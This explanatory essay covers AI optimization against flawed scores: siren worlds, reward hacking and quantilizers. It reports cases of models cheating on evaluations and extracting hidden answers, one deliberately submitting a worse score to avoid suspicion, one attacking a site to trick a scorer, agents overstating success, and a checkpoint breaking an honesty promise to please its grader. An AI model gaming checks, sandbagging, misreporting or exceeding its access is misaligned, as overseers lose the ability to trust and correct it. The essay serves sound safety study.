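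### Options selected to pass inspection

Stuart Armstrong, another early AI safety researcher, describes an extreme case of this problem in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). He imagines a malicious machine that can only design possible futures, which people inspect and then approve or reject. It would design a siren world, which seems irresistible but hides terrible suffering. A whole future is far more complicated than any inspection of it, so the machine could hide a great deal.

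The argument holds even without the machine, because an unrestricted search through all possible futures can find siren worlds if they are possible. Armstrong grants that good worlds might outnumber them, since hiding misery takes extra effort. But he expects the highest-ranked worlds to be marketing worlds, which contain no deliberate evil but are optimized entirely to pass inspection. He compares a population of happy people living as they please with a population of puppets. Whatever the inspector measures, the puppets' controller can make them display more of it than the happy people do. Adding another check doesn't solve this, because the search will then favor worlds that pass that check too.

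Training favored the wrong answers that Zhou and Wen and colleagues studied because they looked right, so they are small versions of a marketing world. How far this comparison extends depends on how much a judge can miss. A judge with access to the shop's records can check every claim in a short reply, but it can't check everything in a plan that would change thousands of things over many years.

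Armstrong's main remedy is to search less. Marketing worlds are rare, so picking at random from all the worlds that people would call acceptable would probably give a good one. Picking the best of 1,000 random worlds would almost certainly avoid marketing worlds, but it would probably find nothing worth having. He guesses that finding good worlds this way would require searching at least a trillion worlds.

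He also suggests considering only the futures that could follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions that people already think important. That gives 2^25 (about 33 million) futures, which are much more likely than random ones to include something acceptable. The method fails if one of those decisions is whether to switch on a machine that itself optimizes for passing inspection.

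## Agents that know what was meant and do something else

A judge that rewards a wrong answer has usually mistaken it for a right one, but agents sometimes do the wrong thing without making such a mistake. Suppose the shop gives an agent access to its support system and asks it to clear a backlog of 200 complaints. A counter shows how many are still open. The agent marks every complaint as closed without answering any of them, and the counter drops to zero.

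The agent may have misread the request and taken "clear" to mean "archive". Or it may have compared thousands of plans by its own judgment of what the shop would want, and overrated one whose only merit was an empty queue. Or it may have known that the shop wanted its customers helped, and closed the complaints anyway because its training had rewarded getting such counters to zero. The third case would illustrate Yudkowsky's distinction between what a machine can predict and what it prefers.

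Edge instantiation of intent occurs only when an agent searches for a plan using its own judgment of what was meant and settles on one that it overrates. Misreading a request is a different failure, because it involves no search and a better grasp of ordinary requests would prevent it. An agent that closes complaints to lower the complaint counter is also a different case. It has found an extreme way to lower the count, but it didn't use its idea of what the shop wants to choose that plan, and that idea could be perfectly accurate.

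### Telling the explanations apart

The closed complaints look the same whatever caused the agent's behavior. To find the cause, the shop has to change one thing at a time and see whether the behavior changes.

| Test | Agent misread the request | Agent's notion of intent is wrong there | Agent pursued the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the shop would want this | Yes | Yes | No, if it answers honestly |
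| Make the request clearer | Behaves well | May still fail | May still fail |
| Change the score but not the request | No change | No change | Behavior follows the score |
| Remove the score and search more options | Little change | Gets worse | No score left to pursue |

Asking the model is the easiest test, but the question can hint at the answer, because people rarely ask whether a customer would have wanted something unless they doubt it. The shop would learn more by showing a fresh copy of the model several plans, some honest, and asking about each. Even then, a "no" shows only that the model can answer correctly when asked, and it may never have considered the question while working.

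Changing the score is harder to arrange but more direct. It can still mislead, because an agent that sincerely serves the shop might follow the counter as evidence of what the shop cares about.

### Cheating after a request not to

METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do on their own, reported in 2025 that leading models often gamed the scoring of its tasks. METR tried adding various sentences to the instructions for OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it acts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, reproduces the results.

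| Added to the instructions | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to stick to the methods the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to engage in reward hacking | 70% |
| A claim that the script will speed up research on Alzheimer's disease, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

The differences between the rows may mean little. With 20 runs per prompt, for example, 95% and 70% would be 19 runs and 14, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. But no sentence came close to stopping the behavior. If o3 had simply misread the task, a plain request to use the intended methods should have helped.

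The model could still have misjudged which methods the designer intended, since a task that rewards speed can make tricks seem acceptable. Some evidence from other models supports this possibility. In a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, which Rogero also describes, 72% of reward hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning, and Thaman thought that models often framed their exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A model that believes this is too ready to count its own shortcuts as intended. The rationale might also be an excuse for a choice that training had already made likely.

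Concealment is harder to explain as a mistake, because a model that thought its method was allowed would have no reason to hide it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers. The model then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

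In an evaluation published in June, METR (2026) found the same behavior in a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent program. Cheating here meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

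METR had meant to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

- With cheating attempts marked as failures, METR's usual practice, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40.
- With cheating attempts thrown out, it was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.
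- With cheating attempts counted as successes, it was over 270 hours.

The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest. METR considers none of them a robust measure of the model's ability, and it believes, based on other evidence, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the longer tasks, so the model must have cheated on every attempt at them. A developer who had watched the model only on tasks where it stayed honest would have had a poor idea of how it behaved on those longer tasks.

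METR adds that the wording of a task and the prompts in the agent program can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR was somewhat reassured by how open the misbehavior was, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehavior, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

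METR and the safety group Redwood Research concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mainly trying to learn how a test's automated scorer worked so they could trick it (reported in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### Whether better understanding reduces cheating

If understanding a request tended to make models comply with it, more capable models should cheat less. The results Rogero collects are mixed. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a test of how readily models exploit test cases, found the same pattern, except among Claude models. SpecBench, a test of long programming tasks, found less cheating among more capable models.

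Part of this may be because a better model can find shortcuts that a weaker one would miss, even though it needs fewer of them on a task of fixed difficulty. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. This resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, but it doesn't prove that the agents knew they were breaking a rule, because programmers also try another command when one fails.

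Anthropic's work bears most directly on whether a model's behavior on ordinary requests predicts its behavior elsewhere. Its researchers found that a model that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so someone who had only chatted with the model would have seen a well-behaved assistant.

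The remedy that worked better is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still take the shortcut, but it is then following its instructions, so the reward does not train it to act against what people want. As Rogero notes, nobody understands well why this works, and other researchers have found gaps in it. Its success does suggest that a model's understanding of what the developer permits affects what it learns from a reward.

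Agents also cheat outside tests. Transluce, a research group, searched SWE-chat, a collection of records from real programming sessions, for agents that overstated their success or weakened checks on their work. It often found both, and nearly 2% of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. Programmers don't normally show their agents a score, so if pursuit of a score explains these cases, the agents must have learned that habit in training.

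### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that serves its users and a model that seeks its grader's approval behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two by giving models false beliefs about what the grader rewards.

The researchers trained models further on invented memos, news articles and academic papers that presented the false belief as true. Each set contained about 4,600 documents, which described what people or graders preferred but never showed a model acting on it. The researchers didn't simply put the grader's preference in the prompt because capable models tend to recognize this as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote its code in the style that users were supposed to prefer.

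Early trials confirmed that a single belief isn't enough. A model that learned what one authority preferred often inferred that the others must prefer it too, so its behavior changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The researchers therefore gave each model two opposed beliefs. One copy learned that graders reward double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

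gap = rate when the grader rewards a behavior and the other party opposes it − rate when the preferences are swapped.

A positive gap means the model favors its grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b: one to satisfy the grader, one to satisfy the users and one to satisfy OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly indicated which of these each version had learned to satisfy.

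They then tested checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) of a version of o3 that OpenAI was training for capability without any safety training. In the task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing and leadership prefers honesty | Promise broken when the preferences are swapped | Gap |
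|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Swapping the preferences changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one, which broke its promise 87% of the time in one condition and 9% in the other. In the 9% condition, the late checkpoint mostly kept its promise even though its documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task. It did so because it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

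The model's preference for the grader also rose with training, on average, across 14 programming tests that involved only style. When two other authorities disagreed, such as users and leadership, the model's preference between them stayed flat or changed much less. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to its grader in particular, and not just more responsive to any belief the researchers gave it.

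In its written reasoning, the model often acknowledged that the grader conflicted with what was meant, and chose the grader anyway. This counts against the objection that, because developers build the graders, a model might reasonably treat a grader as better evidence of what they want than their leaders' statements. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but data accompanying the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The late checkpoint explicitly set the request aside to satisfy the grader. The request was unambiguous, though Højmark and colleagues say they picked this transcript as a striking one.

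They limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, mostly programming, and can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favored one side. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training a released model would have. Within those limits, this is the clearest demonstration that heavy training can lead a model to do something other than what it knows people want.

### Which notion was at fault

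These cases refute the idea that a model will do what people mean once it understands them. They are much weaker evidence for edge instantiation of intent, because the agents were scored by hidden tests, graders and checking programs, not by their own notion of intent. Wang and colleagues classify such exploits by what the model takes advantage of. A model that gives long or flattering answers exploits surface features that a score happens to reward. A model that rewrites tests or tampers with logs exploits the environment in which the scoring takes place, which it can do even if it understands the request perfectly.

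An episode at OpenAI comes closer to the failure that Yudkowsky predicted. The company trained a reward model to favor a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model scored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures higher than comparable answers that didn't. As Rogero recounts, the models trained against it learned to mention such creatures, and OpenAI then used their answers to train newer models, several of which mentioned them excessively. The reward model's learned estimate of what people wanted was wrong in one respect, and optimization exploited the error. But the error was in a separate scoring model, as with Meta's heart predictor, and it did little harm.

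### Long simulated jobs

An agent with an open-ended goal, such as making money, can push it too far. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees over more than 20 million tokens per run. According to their abstract, quoted by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops from which it rarely recovered.

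These failures lost money, so they don't resemble a ruthless pursuit of profit. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) filled up, so a simple lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them. The models they tested are far behind the current leaders, and an agent has to run the business competently before anyone can learn whether it would run it in a way the owner would hate.

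*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) looked more directly for runaway behavior, using goals that an agent can overshoot. In one test, the agent must keep two quantities near their targets while random changes push them up and down, much as a body regulates its temperature and blood sugar. At each step it chooses how much to add to each quantity, then sees the new levels and a reward that falls when either is too high or too low. The paper tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in ten trials of 100 steps each.

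Both models largely succeeded with one quantity. With two, they often did well for a while and then began adding to one of them without limit. In one of GPT-4o mini's trials, the second quantity was already 301 units too high after step 30, so the model should have added nothing. Instead it added 15, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325 at step 99. The trial ended with that quantity almost 11,000 units above its target.

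In another test, the agent could collect at most ten units per step, divided between two goods. Each additional unit of a good was worth less as its total grew, so a balanced split was best. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split, but from step 11 it took ten units of the first good and none of the second, and it finished with 1,076 and 154. If each total were worth its square root, for example, that outcome would be worth 45.2, compared with 49.6 for an even split of the same units. An explicit hint about balance helped considerably but did not prevent every failure.

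Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the models to runaway optimizers and suggest that the models may default to maximizing a single thing when confused. But in the first test the reward fell as the quantity rose, so a system pursuing reward would have stopped. The models also did not choose these actions by searching for whatever best matched the instructions.

Another of their hypotheses, self-imitation drift, fits the step-by-step records better. It holds that the model continues the pattern of its own recent actions instead of responding to the situation. A program trained to predict text would tend to continue a run like 15, 20, 25. In a trial with the hint, GPT-4o mini divided its ten units 5–5, 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10, and stayed at 0–10 to the end.

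Researchers could test this by hiding the model's earlier actions while still showing it the current levels. If the runaway behavior disappeared, self-imitation would be the likely cause. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also ask what would happen if the model never saw a reward. If it drifted just as far, the reward would be very unlikely to be the cause.

The published examples were chosen to illustrate the failures, not to compare models, and in some trials the models did well to the end. Both models were small and are now old. The results do show that good behavior over 30 steps can be a poor guide to behavior over the next 70, but the difference was the length of the task, and optimization pressure stayed low throughout.

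### Searching through programs

Real searches have exploited their scores for decades, usually without understanding the task. Rogero recalls a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the course, and a simulated body that used a bug to slide along instead of learning to walk. The algorithms behind them did not understand the purpose of racing or walking.

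AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, combines such a search with language models that do understand the task. The models propose changes to a program, an automated evaluator runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Suppose the shop used a system like this to find a program that plans delivery routes with the shortest total distance. If the evaluator added up the distances but did not check that every parcel arrived, the program with the best possible score would leave all the vans in the garage, because they would then drive zero kilometers.

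The language models proposing the changes would surely know that the shop wants its parcels delivered. That knowledge might make them less likely to suggest such a program, but if one suggested it even once, the evaluator would rank it first. The fault would be in a few lines of scoring code, and the shop could fix it by adding one more line.

The search would test a learned notion of intent if the evaluator were replaced by an AI judge instructed to score each program by how well it does what the shop wants. The judge would immediately reject programs that leave vans idle. It might miss a program that silently skips the three most remote addresses on busy days, which would score slightly better on distance than any program that makes every delivery. Zhou's experiment, in which a small model judged its own programs, was a search of this kind, but it chose from at most 16 candidates.

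## Whether an AI system would maximize its notion of intent at all

If an agent thinks of three sensible plans and carries out one of them, it does almost no harm that its method of judging plans overrates one in a million. Several writers therefore respond to the worry about edge instantiation by arguing that AI systems would not maximize their notion of what people want, however accurate that notion is.

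### Writing what a person might write

When a language model answers a customer, it draws each fragment of text from a probability distribution learned largely from human writing. It doesn't score a million complete replies and keep the best. In one forum exchange, a participant said that current language models don't really cause edge instantiation, plausibly because they have many built-in pulls toward normal behavior, but he was unsure this would last in a system creative enough to find unconventional plans.

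Another participant answered that current models already do it when people give them a goal in an odd situation. Someone playing the building game Minecraft asked Claude Sonnet to collect wood, and it took the wood from a person's house. When told to protect a player, it teleported to his side and walled him in whenever monsters were near, which kept him safe but unable to move.

The participant who doubted this thought the model might have damaged the house only because it saw too little of the game. The other replied that an instruction not to break the house could have prevented the damage. If so, the case looks more like a misread request than edge instantiation, which tends to persist even when the request is clearer. The walls are closer to the old stories, because the model sacrificed everything else to give the player more safety than he wanted. But the model probably considered very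 few ways to protect him, so a poor first idea explains the walls at least as well as a search does.

Training moves a model away from human writing. The usual penalty on KL divergence limits only the average change, so particular replies can still become far more likely. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the policy moved only 0.07 nats but made certain extreme replies 4.5 million times as likely.

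### Values that choose what to think about

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that even a system that plans very well need not search for flaws in its own values. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* calls robust grading, which means having a score that stays accurate on every plan an agent could find, "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

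Turner illustrates the idea with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy comes to care about whatever she would rate as hard work, and in the other, he cares about working hard. Both boys study at first. As the boy who cares about ratings gets smarter, he looks for whatever raises his score in his mental model of her. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates time near the gym a little too highly. Eventually he finds a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard that scores ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such scribbles.

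On this view, values are habits of decision that apply in particular situations. Liking candy consists of thousands of small influences, such as reaching for candy when it is in sight, and someone who lost a few of them would still like candy. The person may have no number in their head to maximize. An agent that can think about its own thinking would also avoid ideas likely to mislead it. For example, an agent that wants diamonds would avoid imagining a very persuasive hostile machine, because it can predict that doing so won't produce any diamonds.

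Turner sketches a planner that starts with a plan to do nothing, thinks of five changes, adopts the first that it expects to yield more diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. Suppose it overrates one change in 1,000. A single batch of five has only a 0.5% chance of containing an overrated change, but over 1,000 batches the chance of encountering at least one rises to 99.3%. Small batches therefore don't keep optimization pressure low on their own. The planner must also steer away from misleading ideas, so it has to predict which ideas are misleading.

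One critic asked why training would produce a boy who values hard work instead of one who values something close to it. He might value difficult challenges, and enroll in harder and harder courses while his grades fell. A trainer who mistakes pictures of diamonds for diamonds may reward an agent for making pictures, and the agent may then put all its ability into making more. Turner answered that values can differ somewhat without ruining the result, whereas one badly overrated plan can ruin a search for the highest-rated plan. Another critic thought that the conflict was still there but harder to see, because a programmer may see an exploit where the agent sees a brilliant new way to make diamonds.

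Turner makes a good case that an agent need not try to fool itself, but its values may still differ from ours. He also says explicitly that his argument is about how a trained agent makes decisions, and he doesn't object to using a grader in training. But training reinforces any behavior the grader overrates, whether or not the agent aims for a high score, so a developer who uses a grader to instill good values still needs it to be accurate on the behavior that arises during training.

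### A random choice among the best ordinary options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed limiting how strongly a system selects for high scores. Her quantilizer takes actions from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction, q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

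Picking from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each action there by 1/q and rules out the rest. For every action,

probability under the quantilizer ≤ ordinary probability / q.

Multiplying both sides by the harm the action does, and adding up over all actions, gives

expected harm ≤ expected harm of ordinary behavior / q.

At q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of ordinary behavior. This bound holds no matter how wrong the score is, and it covers harms nobody has thought of. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

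If one in 10,000 of the shop's ordinary replies contains a false promise that outscores every honest reply, a 0.01-quantilizer sends a false promise to one customer in 100. Best-of-n sampling obeys a similar bound, since it makes no reply more than n times as likely as it ordinarily is. At n = 100, this limits false promises to at most one customer in 100, but at n = 1,000,000 the bound is too loose to be of much use.

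The quantilizer's limit applies to each action separately, unlike a KL penalty. A quantilizer only 0.07 nats from its base distribution could make any reply at most 1.07 times as likely, compared with 4.5 million times for the policy with heavy-tailed errors.

The same limit applies to good actions. If the shop's staff would write a brilliant reply once in a billion messages, a 0.01-quantilizer writes it at most once in ten million. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formula for the trade-off. Suppose the score never underrates an action, and that ordinary behavior loses at most k on average through things the score leaves out. Then

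average true value ≥ average score of the top fraction q − k/q.

The table applies this to invented scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Fraction q | Average score | Guaranteed true value if k = 0.01 | Guaranteed true value if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.67 | −7.33 |
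| 0.001 | 3.37 | −6.63 | −96.63 |

When ordinary behavior is fairly safe, choosing from the top hundredth instead of the top tenth barely changes the guarantee, because the higher score offsets the extra risk. When ordinary behavior is ten times as risky, the same change makes the guarantee useless. These guarantees describe the worst case, and the actual result could be much better. But a developer who wants a firm guarantee has to give up a lot of performance. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of a million draws averages 4.86 standard deviations above the mean.

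The bound also weakens over repeated choices. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and staff would take each one time in 100, or all three about once in a million attempts. A 0.01-quantilizer that chooses one step at a time could be certain to take all three. Choosing among whole three-step plans would keep the risk to at most one in 10,000, but the shop would then need a base distribution over whole plans. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that much depends on how designers specify the base distribution.

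Carey also shows that if the score can overrate or underrate actions by any amount, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. If the score can underrate actions without limit but overrate them only by a limited amount, either imitation or maximizing gives a better guarantee than anything in between.

Carey then tried quantilizers on three computer tasks with misleading scores. In the first, a car between two hills is supposed to reach a finish line quickly, but the score rewards being far to the right. A program trained to maximize the score stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, a simulated robot is supposed to hop forward but gets points for leaning forward, and the maximizer made it lean until it fell over. In the third, a pinball player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want.

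The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human attempts, and they beat the maximizers by the true standard on all three tasks. Compared with a program that imitated all the human attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at pinball and driving. The pinball result is surprising because pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. Scarce data may partly explain it, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games.

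For short replies, the shop could approximate a quantilizer without any training by drawing 1,000 replies from a language model, scoring them, and sending a random one from the top ten. Doing this for an agent that works for weeks is much harder. In a comment thread in the newsletter of the research group Forethought, a proponent of risk-averse AI systems called the idea cool but thought that how to train a quantilizer was an open problem.

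### Why developers add search anyway

People who expect trouble reply that developers won't be satisfied with ordinary behavior. Marklund and colleagues contrast objectives based directly on an agent's actions, as in imitation, with objectives based on outcomes. Imitation can't easily teach a system to do what nobody knows how to do, but with an outcome-based objective, a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. They think the great promise of superintelligence relies on outcome-based objectives, and that the danger comes from them too.

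Developers already go beyond imitation by using reinforcement learning and searches like AlphaEvolve's. A single step that selects strongly for a high score can undo restraint in the rest of the system. For example, the shop's model could sample a million ordinary replies, and a few lines of code could then pick the one with the highest rating.

A restrained system might also build an unrestrained one, as a satisficer could. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer can avoid this problem if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. That condition is doubtful for agents that write software, because programmers run optimizers all the time. Suppose one ordinary solution in 200 to the shop's delivery problem delegates the routes to a program that minimizes distance and ignores everything else, and these solutions score highest. A 0.01-quantilizer would choose one of them half the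 time.

Training can also turn a cautious system into a stronger optimizer. If the shop trains a new model on a 0.01-quantilizer's replies and then quantilizes again with that model as the base distribution, the bound on harm rises from 100 to 10,000 times the original level. A third round raises it to a million times.

Some pessimists add that a developer who limits search will lose to a competitor who doesn't. Turner thinks the reverse is true, because a system that searches every possible plan must also spend effort protecting its score against the plans it finds. He is probably right about a search that thorough. But Gao and colleagues found that moderate search improves results before it harms them, so developers have good reason to do some searching. If they can see quality falling, they also have good reason to stop.

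### Motives that reject options

Carlsmith concedes much of this in his 2025 essay on how human-like safe AI motivations need to be, written shortly before he joined Anthropic. He accepts that a system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible would create a world roughly worthless to people, and that current methods probably can't get such goals exactly right. But he denies that anyone needs to build this kind of system. Even one with perfect goals would probably take control of the world, then use that control well, and he wants to avoid the takeover too.

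Carlsmith would rather have systems that follow instructions and reject options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. This kind of motive applies to actions rather than distant outcomes and works as a filter. For example, an honest person discards the lies and chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, without searching for the most honest thing anyone could say. He compares this filtering to recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs, which he thinks requires a less exact concept of a cat than making the most cat-like image possible.

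Carlsmith imagines an AI system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but sometimes differs from it elsewhere. People also disagree about what counts as honest in odd hypothetical cases, yet we can trust people who disagree in this way even in an unusual situation. So a difference between the system's concept and ours doesn't show that it will do something terrible in the situations it actually meets. He has seen arguments that slightly wrong goals lead to worthless futures, but no comparable argument that slightly wrong rules of conduct lead to attempts to seize power.

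How well a filter protects people depends on what the system does with the options that pass. Suppose the shop adds an honesty check that misses one false promise in 100. If the shop sends the first reply that passes, a false promise reaches about one customer in a million. Now suppose the shop uses the same check but drafts a million replies for each message, 100 of which contain false promises, and sends the highest-rated one that passes. At least one false promise passes the check for 63% of messages, and the shop then sends a false promise because those replies are rated highest.

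Carlsmith recognizes this problem as a version of the nearest unblocked strategy. He expects people to want some systems that pursue long-term results, such as earning money over ten years without breaking the law, and he grants that these systems would have an incentive to get around every rule in the way. A system must also give each rule the right weight, because it will break a rule with too little weight when doing so helps it reach its goal, and too much weight will make it too cautious to be useful. The late o3 checkpoint, which had no safety training, seems to have given honesty too little weight when it broke its promise in order to satisfy its grader.

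Carlsmith would rely on AI systems' motives, but he would also restrict the harmful options available to them and use systems of intermediate ability to help make stronger ones safe. Intermediate systems would have fewer ways than stronger ones to get around a rule, and people could check more of their work. His case is therefore strongest where optimization pressure is moderate.

### Asking when a concept stops applying

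A filter also has to handle situations that its concepts never covered. Armstrong, who described siren worlds, works on this problem under the name "concept extrapolation". In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes an AI system that learns from pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. At first, the faces and the words always agree, so the system doesn't need to distinguish them. Later it gains the ability to change the words, and it could get its reward by writing "happy" on a picture of an unsmiling person.

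Armstrong wants the system to notice when the two features no longer occur together and to generate several interpretations of its reward. It could then ask people which one they intended. Systems that fail to do this are easy to produce. In the video game CoinRun, agents trained to reach a coin at the far right of each level learned to run right, and they ignored the coin when researchers put it somewhere else.

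A system needs the right data to notice such a split. In one of Armstrong's examples, every training picture shows one digit above another, and the digits are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve in each digit would classify the pictures equally well. Unlabeled pictures of a zero above a one would show the system that the top and bottom digits can vary separately. Similarly, the shop's system could learn to separate "promises delivery tomorrow" from "serves the customer well" if it saw records of parcels that didn't arrive.

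If nobody is available to answer, the system can try to satisfy every candidate to some extent. Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the candidate values. With ten units of effort and two candidates, the system maximizes

log x + log(10 − x),

which gives five units to each. This wastes half the effort but keeps the correct goal from getting nothing. It helps only if the correct goal is on the list. Otherwise the system has no reason to leave anything for it, as with the attributes missing from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's score.

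Filan objected that any concept can be extended in endless ways. Someone who wants a high bank balance might want it high forever, or might want it high until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length and low after that. These wishes eventually become exact opposites, so no compromise satisfies both. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore such reversals unless something in the person's behavior points to one, and that adding logarithms was a placeholder for a better method. He strongly believes, but hasn't proved, that a system with a good model of the world could work out from videos of happy people that the goal is happy people rather than more videos. He considers how hard it is to extend human values mostly a question for experiments.

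### Learning preferences along the way

A system could also treat its notion of intent as permanently unfinished and keep learning what people want while it works. Such a system has its own reason to ask when it is uncertain. Suppose a plan is worth 1 if the shop would approve of it and −20 if it wouldn't, doing nothing is worth 0, and asking subtracts 0.1. If the system is 90% sure of approval, acting without asking has an expected value of −1.1. Asking first, and acting only if the answer is yes, has an expected value of 0.8, so the system asks.

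If the system is 99.99% sure about a plan, acting is worth 0.998 and asking only 0.9, so it acts without asking. This is usually sensible. But a search for the plan with the highest expected value favors plans about which the system is confident and wrong, and it won't ask about those. Learning would help most if people also checked some of the plans that the system considered safe.

People's answers can be wrong too, and the system may influence those answers, as Wen and colleagues' models did. One critic thought Turner's objections applied only to simple graders that nobody updates. Turner doubted that improving the grader and the agent together would help, because an agent that optimizes for high marks can use information about how the grader works to design plans that exploit the grader.

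That reply is less of a problem for a system that wants to do what people value and uses their feedback as evidence of what that is. But such a system has to know when to trust the feedback. As Armstrong said on the AXRP podcast, feedback is reliable exactly when it points toward what people really value, and a system can easily check that only if it already knows what they value.
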